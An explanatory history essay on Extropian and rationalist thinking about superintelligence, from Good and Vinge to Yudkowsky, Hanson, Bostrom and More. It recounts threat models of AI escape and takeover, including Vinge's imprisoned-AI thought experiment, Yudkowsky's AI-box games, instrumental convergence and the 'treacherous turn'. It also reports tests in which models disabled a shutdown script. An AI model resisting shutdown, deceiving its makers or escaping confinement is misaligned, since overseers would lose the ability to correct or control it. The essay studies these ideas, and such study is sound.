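# Transhumanists, rationalists and artificial intelligence since the 1990s

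## Who were the transhumanists and the rationalists?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. It became an organised movement in California at the end of the 1980s, when a few people who called themselves Extropians started a magazine and then an email list. The rationalist community grew partly out of that list. It formed after 2006 around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to teach people to reason better. Many of them also wanted to keep AI from destroying humanity.

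Both groups used a few key terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Writers set the threshold differently, so a forecast of AGI means little without its author's definition. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and leading transhumanist, recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* how the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that such a machine could design still better machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The singularity, which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made famous in a 1993 essay, is the point at which machines smarter than people change the world too fast or too deeply for people to foresee the future. AI alignment is both the problem of making AI systems pursue what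 their makers or users intend and the research on that problem. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### The Extropians

Max More grew up in Bristol, England, as Max O'Connor. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s, and while there became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, which freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then went to the University of Southern California in Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, and there met another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. O'Connor changed his own name to More, which he told the journalist Ed Regis would be "a constant reminder to keep moving forward".

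The two published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in August or September 1988. They made 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). Bell had coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physical tendency towards disorder. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996, and a website replaced the paper edition in 1997. The email list opened in 1991. Sources disagree on when the Extropy Institute, the non-profit behind the magazine, website and email list, was founded. *ANNOUNCE*, by its last president, Natasha Vita-More (2006), gives 1990, while Bostrom gives 1992.

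Bostrom credits the institute with bringing together people who had been working separately. In the 1970s and 1980s, societies had formed for life extension, cryonics, space colonisation and futurism, but they had little contact and no common outlook. The Extropians took up all of these interests. They also hoped for molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom, which might one day repair frozen or ageing bodies. Another hope was mind uploading. As Bostrom describes it, this would mean scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running that network on a powerful computer, where the person would carry on as software. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be conscious, or would be the same person.

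The Extropians differed from other futurists in their politics. Their creed, the Extropian Principles, was published by More in successive versions. James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) reproduces the five principles of the early 1990s: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last, which came from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, expressed a belief that free markets create order without anyone in charge and that the state gets in the way. In 1991 the magazine ran an essay by Bell on privately produced law.

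Max More later softened his position. *The Extropian Principles*, in its 1998 version (More 1998), has seven headings: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. It omits "spontaneous order", and More accepts that people can pursue extropian goals in many kinds of open society, though not under theocracy or authoritarian rule. His readers' views changed less. Hughes reports that in a poll of list participants in February and March 2002, 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist, more than 80% were male and more than half were under 30.

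### Two portraits in the press

Outsiders first heard of the Extropians through journalists. Regis had already written a humorous book about California's futurist fringe, and he attended the institute's first conference in 1994. His article "Meet the Extropians" appeared in *Wired* that October. Hughes says it greatly increased the group's visibility. Giulio Prisco, who went on to write often about the movement, recalls in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that he joined the list after reading Regis's article.

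The other portrait, Jim McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), was a cover story in the British *Observer*, which billed its subject as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". The institute was run from an upstairs office in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. McClellan sat in on a rainy Sunday meeting in Culver City, where members discussed how to keep the institute solvent. They had a greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), a handshake that ended with a reach for the sky, and invented surnames. One regular built props for *Star Trek* and had come to the group through cryonics, after a car crash. Another, Romana Machado, fixed bugs in Apple's Newton handheld computer and had released a free program for hiding encrypted messages. She shared a house in Sunnyvale with two other Extropians to "increase each other's productivity".

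The article is mostly affectionate mockery, but McClellan also noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were "batting around the same ideas". The movement was very small by both his figures and Goertzel's. McClellan reports about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, which is hard to reconcile with 360 members two years earlier unless most readers never joined.

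### Conferences, nanotechnologists and programmers

The Extropy Institute held five conferences called Extro, and its *Extro Conferences* preserves the programmes. Talks on ageing and life extension took up much of the time, but every conference included something on thinking machines.

| Year | Place | Keynote speaker | Session on thinking machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec, roboticist | Keynote, "The Age of Robots" |
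| 1995 | Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | Keynote, "Why Freud was the First Good AI Theorist" |
| 1997 | San Jose | Eric Drexler, nanotechnology theorist | Panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity |
| 1999 | Berkeley | Max More | Panel, "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence" |
| 2001 | San Jose | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Panel, "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" |

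The programmes also show the Extropians' ties to neighbouring groups. Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Peterson spoke at Extro in 1997 and represented Foresight on a panel in 1999. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist at the Xerox PARC laboratory, gave a lecture in 1994 on both cryonics and cryptography. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* spoke in 1997.

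The Extropians also had contact with the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who saw cryptography as a defence against the state. In June 1994 a subscriber to both lists forwarded the Extropians' posting statistics to the Cypherpunks, with a joke about how quiet things had become since one regular left. That message, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson, 1994), lists only 24 posts from 21 people over about a week and a half. Such lulls cannot have been typical, because the surviving archive of the original Extropians list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day.

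### Who really took part

Later accounts of the Extropians tend to list their well-known members. Maxwell Tabarrok's *A double feature on the Extropians* names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Drexler and Minsky among the prominent ones, along with the three men most often suspected of inventing Bitcoin. Goertzel was already associating Minsky, Drexler, Kelly and Kurzweil with the movement in 2000.

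These people took part in different ways. Bostrom, who was there, remembers the thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s as Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, a Russian émigré who designed recommendation software; Hal Finney, a programmer; and Hanson, an economist who wanted to use betting markets to settle scientific questions. By Reboil's count, the magazine's most frequent authors were J. Storrs Hall, with six articles, and Nick Szabo, with four. Moravec wrote two pieces and, according to Hughes, sat on the institute's board. Minsky and Drexler each gave a keynote, and Minsky also joined a panel in 1997. Kurzweil appears on the conference programmes only in 2001. Prisco remembers that Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, mostly read without posting.

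Claims about what the Extropians achieved also need caution. In a comment on Roots of Progress, a newsletter about the history of technology, More objected to a remark that the community had broken up "without directly accomplishing much". He replied that its people "created Bitcoin, developed AI and neural nets, and many other things", all from an institute that two graduate students had started with no money. Part of the Bitcoin claim is well documented. Finney received the first Bitcoin transaction, and Szabo and Wei Dai, another participant, had each proposed earlier forms of electronic cash. But all three denied being Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, so the claim that Extropians created it remains a guess. More named no one to support the claim about AI. Minsky and Moravec had made their careers in the field before *Extropy* existed, and their appearances at Extro don't show that their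 research came from the movement.

The lost archives make all of this harder to settle. Finney recalled in 2006 that the early list had a policy of "quasi-secrecy" about its records, and that much of the discussion had vanished as a result. The surviving archive begins in 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent search tool, covers 256,000 messages over 20 years from the list and its successor. For the first five years, historians have little beyond the magazine, some press reports and participants' fond memories.

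### Outside California

Europeans were involved from early on, and many of them found the Californians' politics tiresome. Bostrom was a doctoral student in London when he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. He told the Extropians' list about it in February 1998. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the aim was to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline. In his history, he adds a second motive, to escape the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. The association included people of all political views, and by the mid-2000s it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Bostrom moved to Oxford, where he set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Sandberg joined him there.

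An earlier group formed in New York around the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 and taught at the New School in the 1960s. Its members were optimists called the UpWingers. He later befriended More and spoke at Extro in 1995. The AI company DeepMind was founded in London in 2010.

The Extropy Institute closed in May 2006, though its email list continued. Vita-More told members that the board considered the institute's mission "essentially completed" and had voted unanimously to close it.

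### From SL4 to LessWrong

By then the movement that led to the rationalists had already split off. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. He stood out on the Extropians list because he cared less about longevity or nanotechnology than about building a machine clever enough to solve those problems for everyone. He also argued that most people cannot think clearly about technologies too many "shock levels" beyond what they know, and he started a list called SL4, short for Shock Level Four, for those who could. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit centred on Yudkowsky, to July of that year. The split was friendly. The institute helped sponsor Extro 5 in 2001, and Yudkowsky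 spoke there on the panel about friendly superintelligence.

The main question on SL4 was whether AGI would be safe by default. Yudkowsky came to argue that it would not, and *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a long-time member, describes how he slowly won the writer over. But even members who agreed with him could not follow the reasoning that Yudkowsky thought the work required, and after one exasperating exchange he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky withdrew to do the research himself, made less progress than he had hoped, and decided that he would first have to teach people to think. Both accounts come from inside the community, but they agree that, for Yudkowsky at least, rationality training began as a way to recruit AI safety researchers.

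Yudkowsky started this teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and Hanson launched in November 2006. He wrote there almost daily on cognitive biases, probability, physics and AI. In early 2009 (February according to LessWrong, March according to the EA Forum) he moved those posts to a new community site, LessWrong, where they became known as the Sequences. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his personal blog. In 2010 Yudkowsky began a novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users had found the site through it.

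### Berkeley and effective altruism

LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak, but its regulars then drifted away. Many had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they could meet in person, often in shared houses. The Center for Applied Rationality, founded in 2012, taught reasoning techniques at workshops. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Popular writers left to start their own blogs, most notably the psychiatrist Scott Alexander with Slate Star Codex. The memoirist thinks this dispersal was good for the community, because it "stopped depending on the founder".

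Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, reached the same circles at about this time. It took its name in 2011. Its founders, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, were Oxford philosophers, and its first concern was global poverty. The memoirist admired it but thought it was for other people until it "started to eat AI safety", and had joined, with a shrug, a year or so later.

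LessWrong hit its low point in 2016 and 2017, after which a new team rebuilt the site. According to the EA Forum, that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit with wider ambitions, in 2021. Lightcone then renovated seven buildings in Berkeley. Its post *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* offered the site for hire at roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects Lightcone thought good for the world. According to GreaterWrong's *Lighthaven*, the campus opened in 2023 and has since hosted LessOnline, a gathering for bloggers; Manifest, a conference on forecasting; and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

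### Overlapping memberships

Transhumanists disagreed about politics, which makes it hard to treat these groups as one movement under a series of names. A few people did move from one group to the next. Hanson went from the Extropians to Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky from the Extropians to everything that followed. But some of the sharpest early criticism of the Extropians came from fellow transhumanists. Goertzel, who wanted to build thinking machines as much as anyone, called their creed "libertarian transhumanism" and saw in it a dismissive and dangerous attitude towards people whom progress would leave behind. He had worked with Chislenko, who once told him, only half joking, that air should be metered and people who could not pay left to suffocate, but who was always generous in daily life. Hughes, who became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association in 2001, wanted governments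 to make enhancement safe and available to all, and urged transhumanists to distance themselves somewhat from their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots".

The later groups also have unclear boundaries. Some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and many effective altruists, especially those who work on poverty or farm animals, have no tie to LessWrong. Other people left the rationalists because they found them dogmatic, and now call themselves post-rationalists. The memoirist, who is one of them, met the Berkeley crowd and was surprised at "how hard many of these so-called rationalists sucked at rationality".

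People who had been on the Extropians list together did not all share a view of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports an online debate about where the technology is heading between More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who were all prominent on the list around the turn of the century. Yudkowsky had once been an evangelist for superintelligence but had since become one of its best-known opponents.

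## What did they expect from thinking machines, and why did some turn from hope to fear?

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about whether superintelligence would be good for people, but hardly at all about how powerful it would be. He and most of the Extropians based their early views of its power on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good, a statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected human intelligence to be "left far behind". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first ultraintelligent machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

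Writers on AI nearly always include this argument, as Gizmodo notes, but they often leave out the paper's opening sentence, which organism.earth reproduces: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good later lost this confidence. James Barrat, who wrote a popular book on AI risk, found a private note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because nations would compete to build the machine and nobody could stop them.

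Good did not say how much better each new design would be, or how long it would take to produce. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress may be very slow. Most of the later dispute about an intelligence explosion is about how large these improvements would be and how quickly they would follow one another.

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that progress would be fast once greater-than-human intelligence existed. Natural selection tests changes on living animals, whereas people can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still, and Vinge expected the result to be as large a break as the one between animals and people. He thought this would probably happen between 2005 and 2030. The intelligence might come from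 computers alone, networks, close links between people and computers, or improved human biology. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a superhuman machine.

Vinge was gloomier than most of his Extropian admirers. He thought nobody could prevent the singularity, because automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only their results. In response, Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that led the jailers to set them free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, since rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than a rival's unrestricted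 model. If people could neither prevent the singularity nor confine the machines, the outcome might be "pretty bad". He mentioned human extinction, and suggested that even worse outcomes might be possible, given the way people treat animals.

In 2003 Vinge added notes to his essay *Technological Singularity*, which a later anthology reprinted. He distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more than a century. He also gave what he had come to consider the best argument against a singularity, that programmers might never learn to organise very complex software. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then bring the same gain, so exponential growth in computing power would produce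 only steady progress in what computers could do.

### The Extropians argue about it

In 1998 Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea of a singularity properly examined. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, but none of those three. Vinge replied to the comments, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September. The comments and a selection of the posts survive, and they contain most of the disagreements people still have about AI.

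Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he saw no reason for it to lead quickly to anything much smarter. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not used it to make themselves smarter. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he concluded. Robin Hanson argued from economics that people make the easiest improvements first. IQ scores had risen for a century and engineers had worked with ever better computers, but progress had not accelerated in either case, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder.

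Hanson then criticized a calculation from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky had supposed that computer speed doubles every two years, and that computers as able as people take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point computing speed becomes infinite. Hanson objected that far more people worked on computer hardware than fifty years earlier, yet the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sum to illustrate feedback, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. He thought he could build a transhuman mind within five years if he had a computer as powerful as the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.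 He expected the singularity to follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

Hanson complained in another post, *Singularity* (1998), that Vinge had turned a modest claim into a radical one. Hanson argued that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world at some time in the next billion years, but few would accept that it would appear within decades and transform the world within a few years. In a reply to Hanson's economic model, Yudkowsky predicted that even a gradual, "weak" singularity would wreck national economies and probably end in wars that killed a significant fraction of mankind.

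They also disagreed about whether anyone could foresee what would follow superhuman intelligence. Vinge had written of an opaque wall across the future. Hanson disagreed, writing that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Finney observed that even insects, which understand nothing about people, predict them well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly, for example, is often right to treat a person as a large animal to avoid. Bostrom thought that people who could foresee nothing would have no reason to try to steer events. Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but granted that he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

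Control received less attention than it would today. Sandberg doubted that any one group could use AI to dominate the rest, since rivals and early prototypes would be everywhere, and even nuclear weapons had not given the United States such power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have whatever values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. He thought one could plausibly exist whose only purpose was to turn the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches", but he couldn't imagine why anyone would build it.

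Hanson was disappointed with the exercise. He concluded that Vinge was claiming little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds, and wrote, "O.K. Uncle." Yudkowsky posted a parody of Genesis in which the mathematician, the economist and the nanotechnologist each see the singularity in terms of their own trade. He included himself as a man who loved intelligence and therefore exalted the singularity above everything else.

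### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The parody was accurate. Yudkowsky (1996) had announced his essay to the Extropians that November in *Sites*, where he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In the 1998 discussion, he warned readers that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

Yudkowsky argued that he could not work out what was ultimately good, but a greater intelligence could, and it would be more likely to act on what it found. The best thing he could do was therefore to bring that intelligence about. If it exterminated humanity, it would have reasons that people would accept if they were as clever. The argument requires that moral questions have true answers and that any sufficiently intelligent mind will be motivated by them. Yudkowsky saw that this might be false, and wrote that if morality came from human evolution instead,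 "I could be suicidally wrong".

Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with all this but distrusted the feeling. He noticed that Yudkowsky had presented the singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination that has helped many successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) went on to propose an institution to build the machine. He and two supporters then set up the Singularity Institute. In its 2001 announcement, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". It planned to build a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which was meant to grow into the first superhuman AI.

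By then Yudkowsky no longer assumed that such a program would turn out well by itself. He wanted it to be "Friendly", which *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines as acting, on the whole, to the benefit of humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, and that designers could not rely on keeping the AI stupid, deceiving it or locking it up, because such measures would fail as it improved. He was still hopeful, because he thought evolution had made people selfish and resentful of their masters, and an AI would not have these traits unless somebody put them there. One objection was that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the solar system into computers and kill everyone in the process. He answered that every listener can tell this would be unfriendly, so an AI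 that fully shared the listener's understanding might avoid it. His table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign, and selective support for the right projects with a plus.

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places his full change of mind between 2000 and 2003, when he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He also tested Vinge's point about confinement in three games between 2002 and 2005, playing a captive AI while a volunteer played its gatekeeper. All three volunteers let him out. He kept the conversations private, and by his own account he lost two later games. The games give some reason to doubt human gatekeepers, but they don't show how often a real system would succeed.

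Yudkowsky stated the fear explicitly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile may end up with a goal that it can best satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Another, built to value the press of a reward button, may fill the solar system with ever larger numbers recording its reward. He considered friendly AI much harder to make than AI that would wipe out humanity. To make the dangerous kind, programmers need only try designs until a few work, "not necessarily understanding why", and combine them into something that improves itself.

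Even so, the institute took years to give up the idea of building the machine. Timelines quotes its tax forms, which until 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2013, as MIRI, it aimed to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, but still reserved the right to build such an intelligence "as necessary". Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky now regards friendly AI as a failed project because developers build their systems as "black boxes" whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

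### Can a clever machine want anything, and would it want power?

Yudkowsky's mature view rests on two premises, which Bostrom later named. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that most final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same few things, such as resources, its own survival and protection against changes to its goals.

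The orthogonality thesis contradicts what Yudkowsky believed in 1998, and it is easiest to defend for simple programs. A chess program with its scoring rule reversed will lose as skilfully as it used to win. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational mind would recognise moral truths and act on them. They may be right, but nobody has shown why recognising a truth about suffering must change what a machine is built to pursue. A better objection is that the thesis covers only whether a brilliant maker of park benches is possible, not whether anyone is likely to build one. Developers train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing and then reward them for behaving helpfully, which may give the models something close to human values. To argue that such a bench-maker is likely, Yudkowsky must also claim that this training produces goals its designers did not intend and cannot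 check, a claim he tries to support with his argument about black boxes.

The short argument for instrumental convergence is that an agent with more resources can usually do more of whatever it is trying to do, and an agent that is switched off can do nothing. The argument doesn't require the agent to hate anyone. In a passage headed "Indifference, Not Malice", the Singularity Institute dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and said the danger was competition for the scarce resources that people need to live.

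Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, had already questioned this premise in 1998. He wrote that bacteria and people both have some claim to dominate the earth because they occupy different niches, and that superintelligent machines might have little reason to want ours. Vinge agreed that they might prefer somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, but added that there could still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains". How well the premise holds also depends on the machine's goal. A machine that must translate one document by noon gains little from seizing territory. Resisting shutdown makes sense only for an agent that plans ahead, cares about results it has yet to achieve, and has a fair chance of succeeding. But companies have a commercial reason to build the kind of agent to which the premise applies best, because they want agents that carry out long,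 open-ended projects.

There is some experimental evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some language models disabled a shutdown script to finish a list of maths problems. Critics suggested that training had simply rewarded the models for completing tasks. That explanation is plausible, but it is compatible with the premise, which never required a separate urge to survive. But interfering with a script in a test doesn't show that a model could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

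Even if both premises are true, humanity could survive if no machine ever became strong enough to overpower everyone else. Whether a machine could become that strong depends largely on how suddenly AI improves and in how many places.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. MIRI later collected their posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom", a comic-book sound effect, stands for a sudden local takeoff, in which one AI in one place improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses the rest of the world.

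Yudkowsky's best evidence was the human brain. It is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a few million years of ordinary selection separate the two species, yet only humans have been to the moon. He concluded that small changes in the design of a mind can have huge effects. The smarter brains that evolution produced did not speed up evolution itself. People use their intelligence to improve their science and tools, but they cannot rewrite their own brains. An AI that could rewrite itself could use each gain in intelligence to make further gains, and could then copy itself onto every computer it could obtain. On this view, past growth curves are a poor guide because nothing in the past could improve its own intelligence in this way.

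Hanson agreed that great change might come quickly. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) read historical trends as pointing to a much faster mode of economic growth in about a century and a half, perhaps sooner if some technology raised returns on investment enough. In a 2008 magazine article, he expected a break "more dramatic than those brought on by the agricultural and industrial revolutions", although the last draft he sent the editors was more cautious. But he denied that one team would capture such a change. Farming and industry each multiplied the rate of growth, but both spread, and the pioneers did not come to rule everyone else. Useful innovations mostly consist of many small ideas, which competitors copy, buy or find for themselves. To win alone, one AI would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, in nearly every field, before anyone noticed.

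Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on what counted as evidence. Hanson distrusted theories with no record of successful predictions, while Yudkowsky thought it pointless to extend a trend once its underlying cause had changed. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the disagreement testable by proposing that each side draw a curve showing how much extra capability a given investment in thinking produces, then say which curves were inconsistent with the historical evidence. The possible evidence included human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs.

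Later events have supported Hanson's view of how AI would develop. Several companies have advanced at much the same time, in public, with vast spending on computers, and they quickly copy one another's methods. No small team working in private has produced a sudden leap. Much of the progress has come from applying more computing power to fairly simple methods, whereas the Singularity Institute had suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, not just better hardware. Research on human intelligence also supports Hanson. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits human success mainly to knowledge that people accumulate and pass on. If they are right, Yudkowsky read too much into the gap between people and chimpanzees.

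Yudkowsky better predicted how general the methods would be. Hanson had expected capable AI to need a large stock of hand-built knowledge and many specialised parts. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, given only the rules of Go, taught itself in three days to beat the earlier version that had defeated a world champion. Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side, and Hanson replied that Go was a single narrow task. That reply is harder to make about language models, which use one general method to write, translate, program and prove theorems, although they learn from humanity's accumulated text. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The main question is still how fast that work will go once people contribute little to it, and neither economic history nor the slower progress since 2008 can settle it.

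### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these blog posts and mailing-list arguments into an academic case and reached some of the people who were founding AI companies. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) called it "markedly more up-to-date, clear, rigorous, and comprehensive" than earlier work. Bostrom warned readers that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

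Bostrom restated the dispute about takeoff as a fraction. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If the system does the work itself, the effort rises in step with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, progress is steady, much as More and Hanson had suggested in 1998. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, intelligence can reach infinity in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's calculation. Nobody knows which case applies, and it may differ from one stage to the next. Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

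If the transition to superintelligence is fast, the leading project may gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. The two premises about goals then make the outcome dangerous by default. Bostrom also argued that an AI's good behaviour in the laboratory proves little. While an AI is weak, it has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, since its makers would correct or switch off one that misbehaved. It may turn on them only when it is strong enough to win, which he called the "treacherous turn". Developers can try to limit an AI's abilities or shape its goals, but Bostrom expected limits to work only for a while.

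The argument is coherent, but it is about an agent with a definite, lasting final goal that it pursues consistently. Today's language models are trained on text, and it is unclear whether they have such a goal or just habits that vary with the situation. If they have only habits, the long, disciplined deception Bostrom described is less likely. But commercial pressure to build agents that work alone for long periods may make his description more accurate over time.

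### Max More's objection

More never accepted that the danger justified holding the technology back. In 2004 he proposed a "proactionary principle" in answer to the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. He wanted people to count the benefits lost to a ban as carefully as the harms it would prevent, and he put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the restriction. He returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays in *Extropic Thoughts*, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

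In January 2026 he put the case directly to Yudkowsky, in the online debate with Sandberg and Vita-More. According to Mindplex, whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, More said that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that AGI could help to prevent it. Those deaths are a real reason not to delay, but they can be weighed against the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or three-quarters of one per cent. Even on the very generous assumption that AGI would end all those deaths at once, a year's delay would save more of the people now living than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction. So More's case is strong if the risk is tiny or if waiting does nothing to reduce it,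 but weak if Yudkowsky is even roughly right about the odds.

They also differed over what kind of safety is good enough. Yudkowsky wanted something close to perfection. Others on the panel preferred the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If four layers each stop nine failures in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in ten thousand gets through. This works well for accidents but less well against an intelligent opponent that looks for places where the holes line up, so the two sides were partly disagreeing about whether AI would be an opponent.

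Yudkowsky, who had marked regulation as a negative in 2001, now called for a global treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Mindplex reports that he would count humanity's survival as a success even if the bombing started a conventional war. His opponents wanted defences instead, such as vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" to deal with harmful AI. Some suggested that people enhance their own brains to keep pace with the machines, as the Extropians had planned from the start. Yudkowsky was sceptical of both ideas.

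Mindplex's writer also countered Yudkowsky by arguing that people are black boxes to one another, yet manage to live together. Vita-More made much the same point about the panel, saying they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned". But people who disagree have roughly equal powers and depend on one another for food, work and protection, whereas Yudkowsky fears a mind that would not need anyone.

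## How did they try to predict when it would happen?

The disagreement between More and Yudkowsky over delay would hardly matter if AGI were two centuries away. Most people in these arguments therefore had a timeline, a forecast of when AGI or something like it would arrive, and some tried hard to base theirs on more than a hunch. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, even proposed a new kind of philosophy "whose aim is prediction". Many early forecasts came from comparing computers with brains.

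### How fast is a brain?

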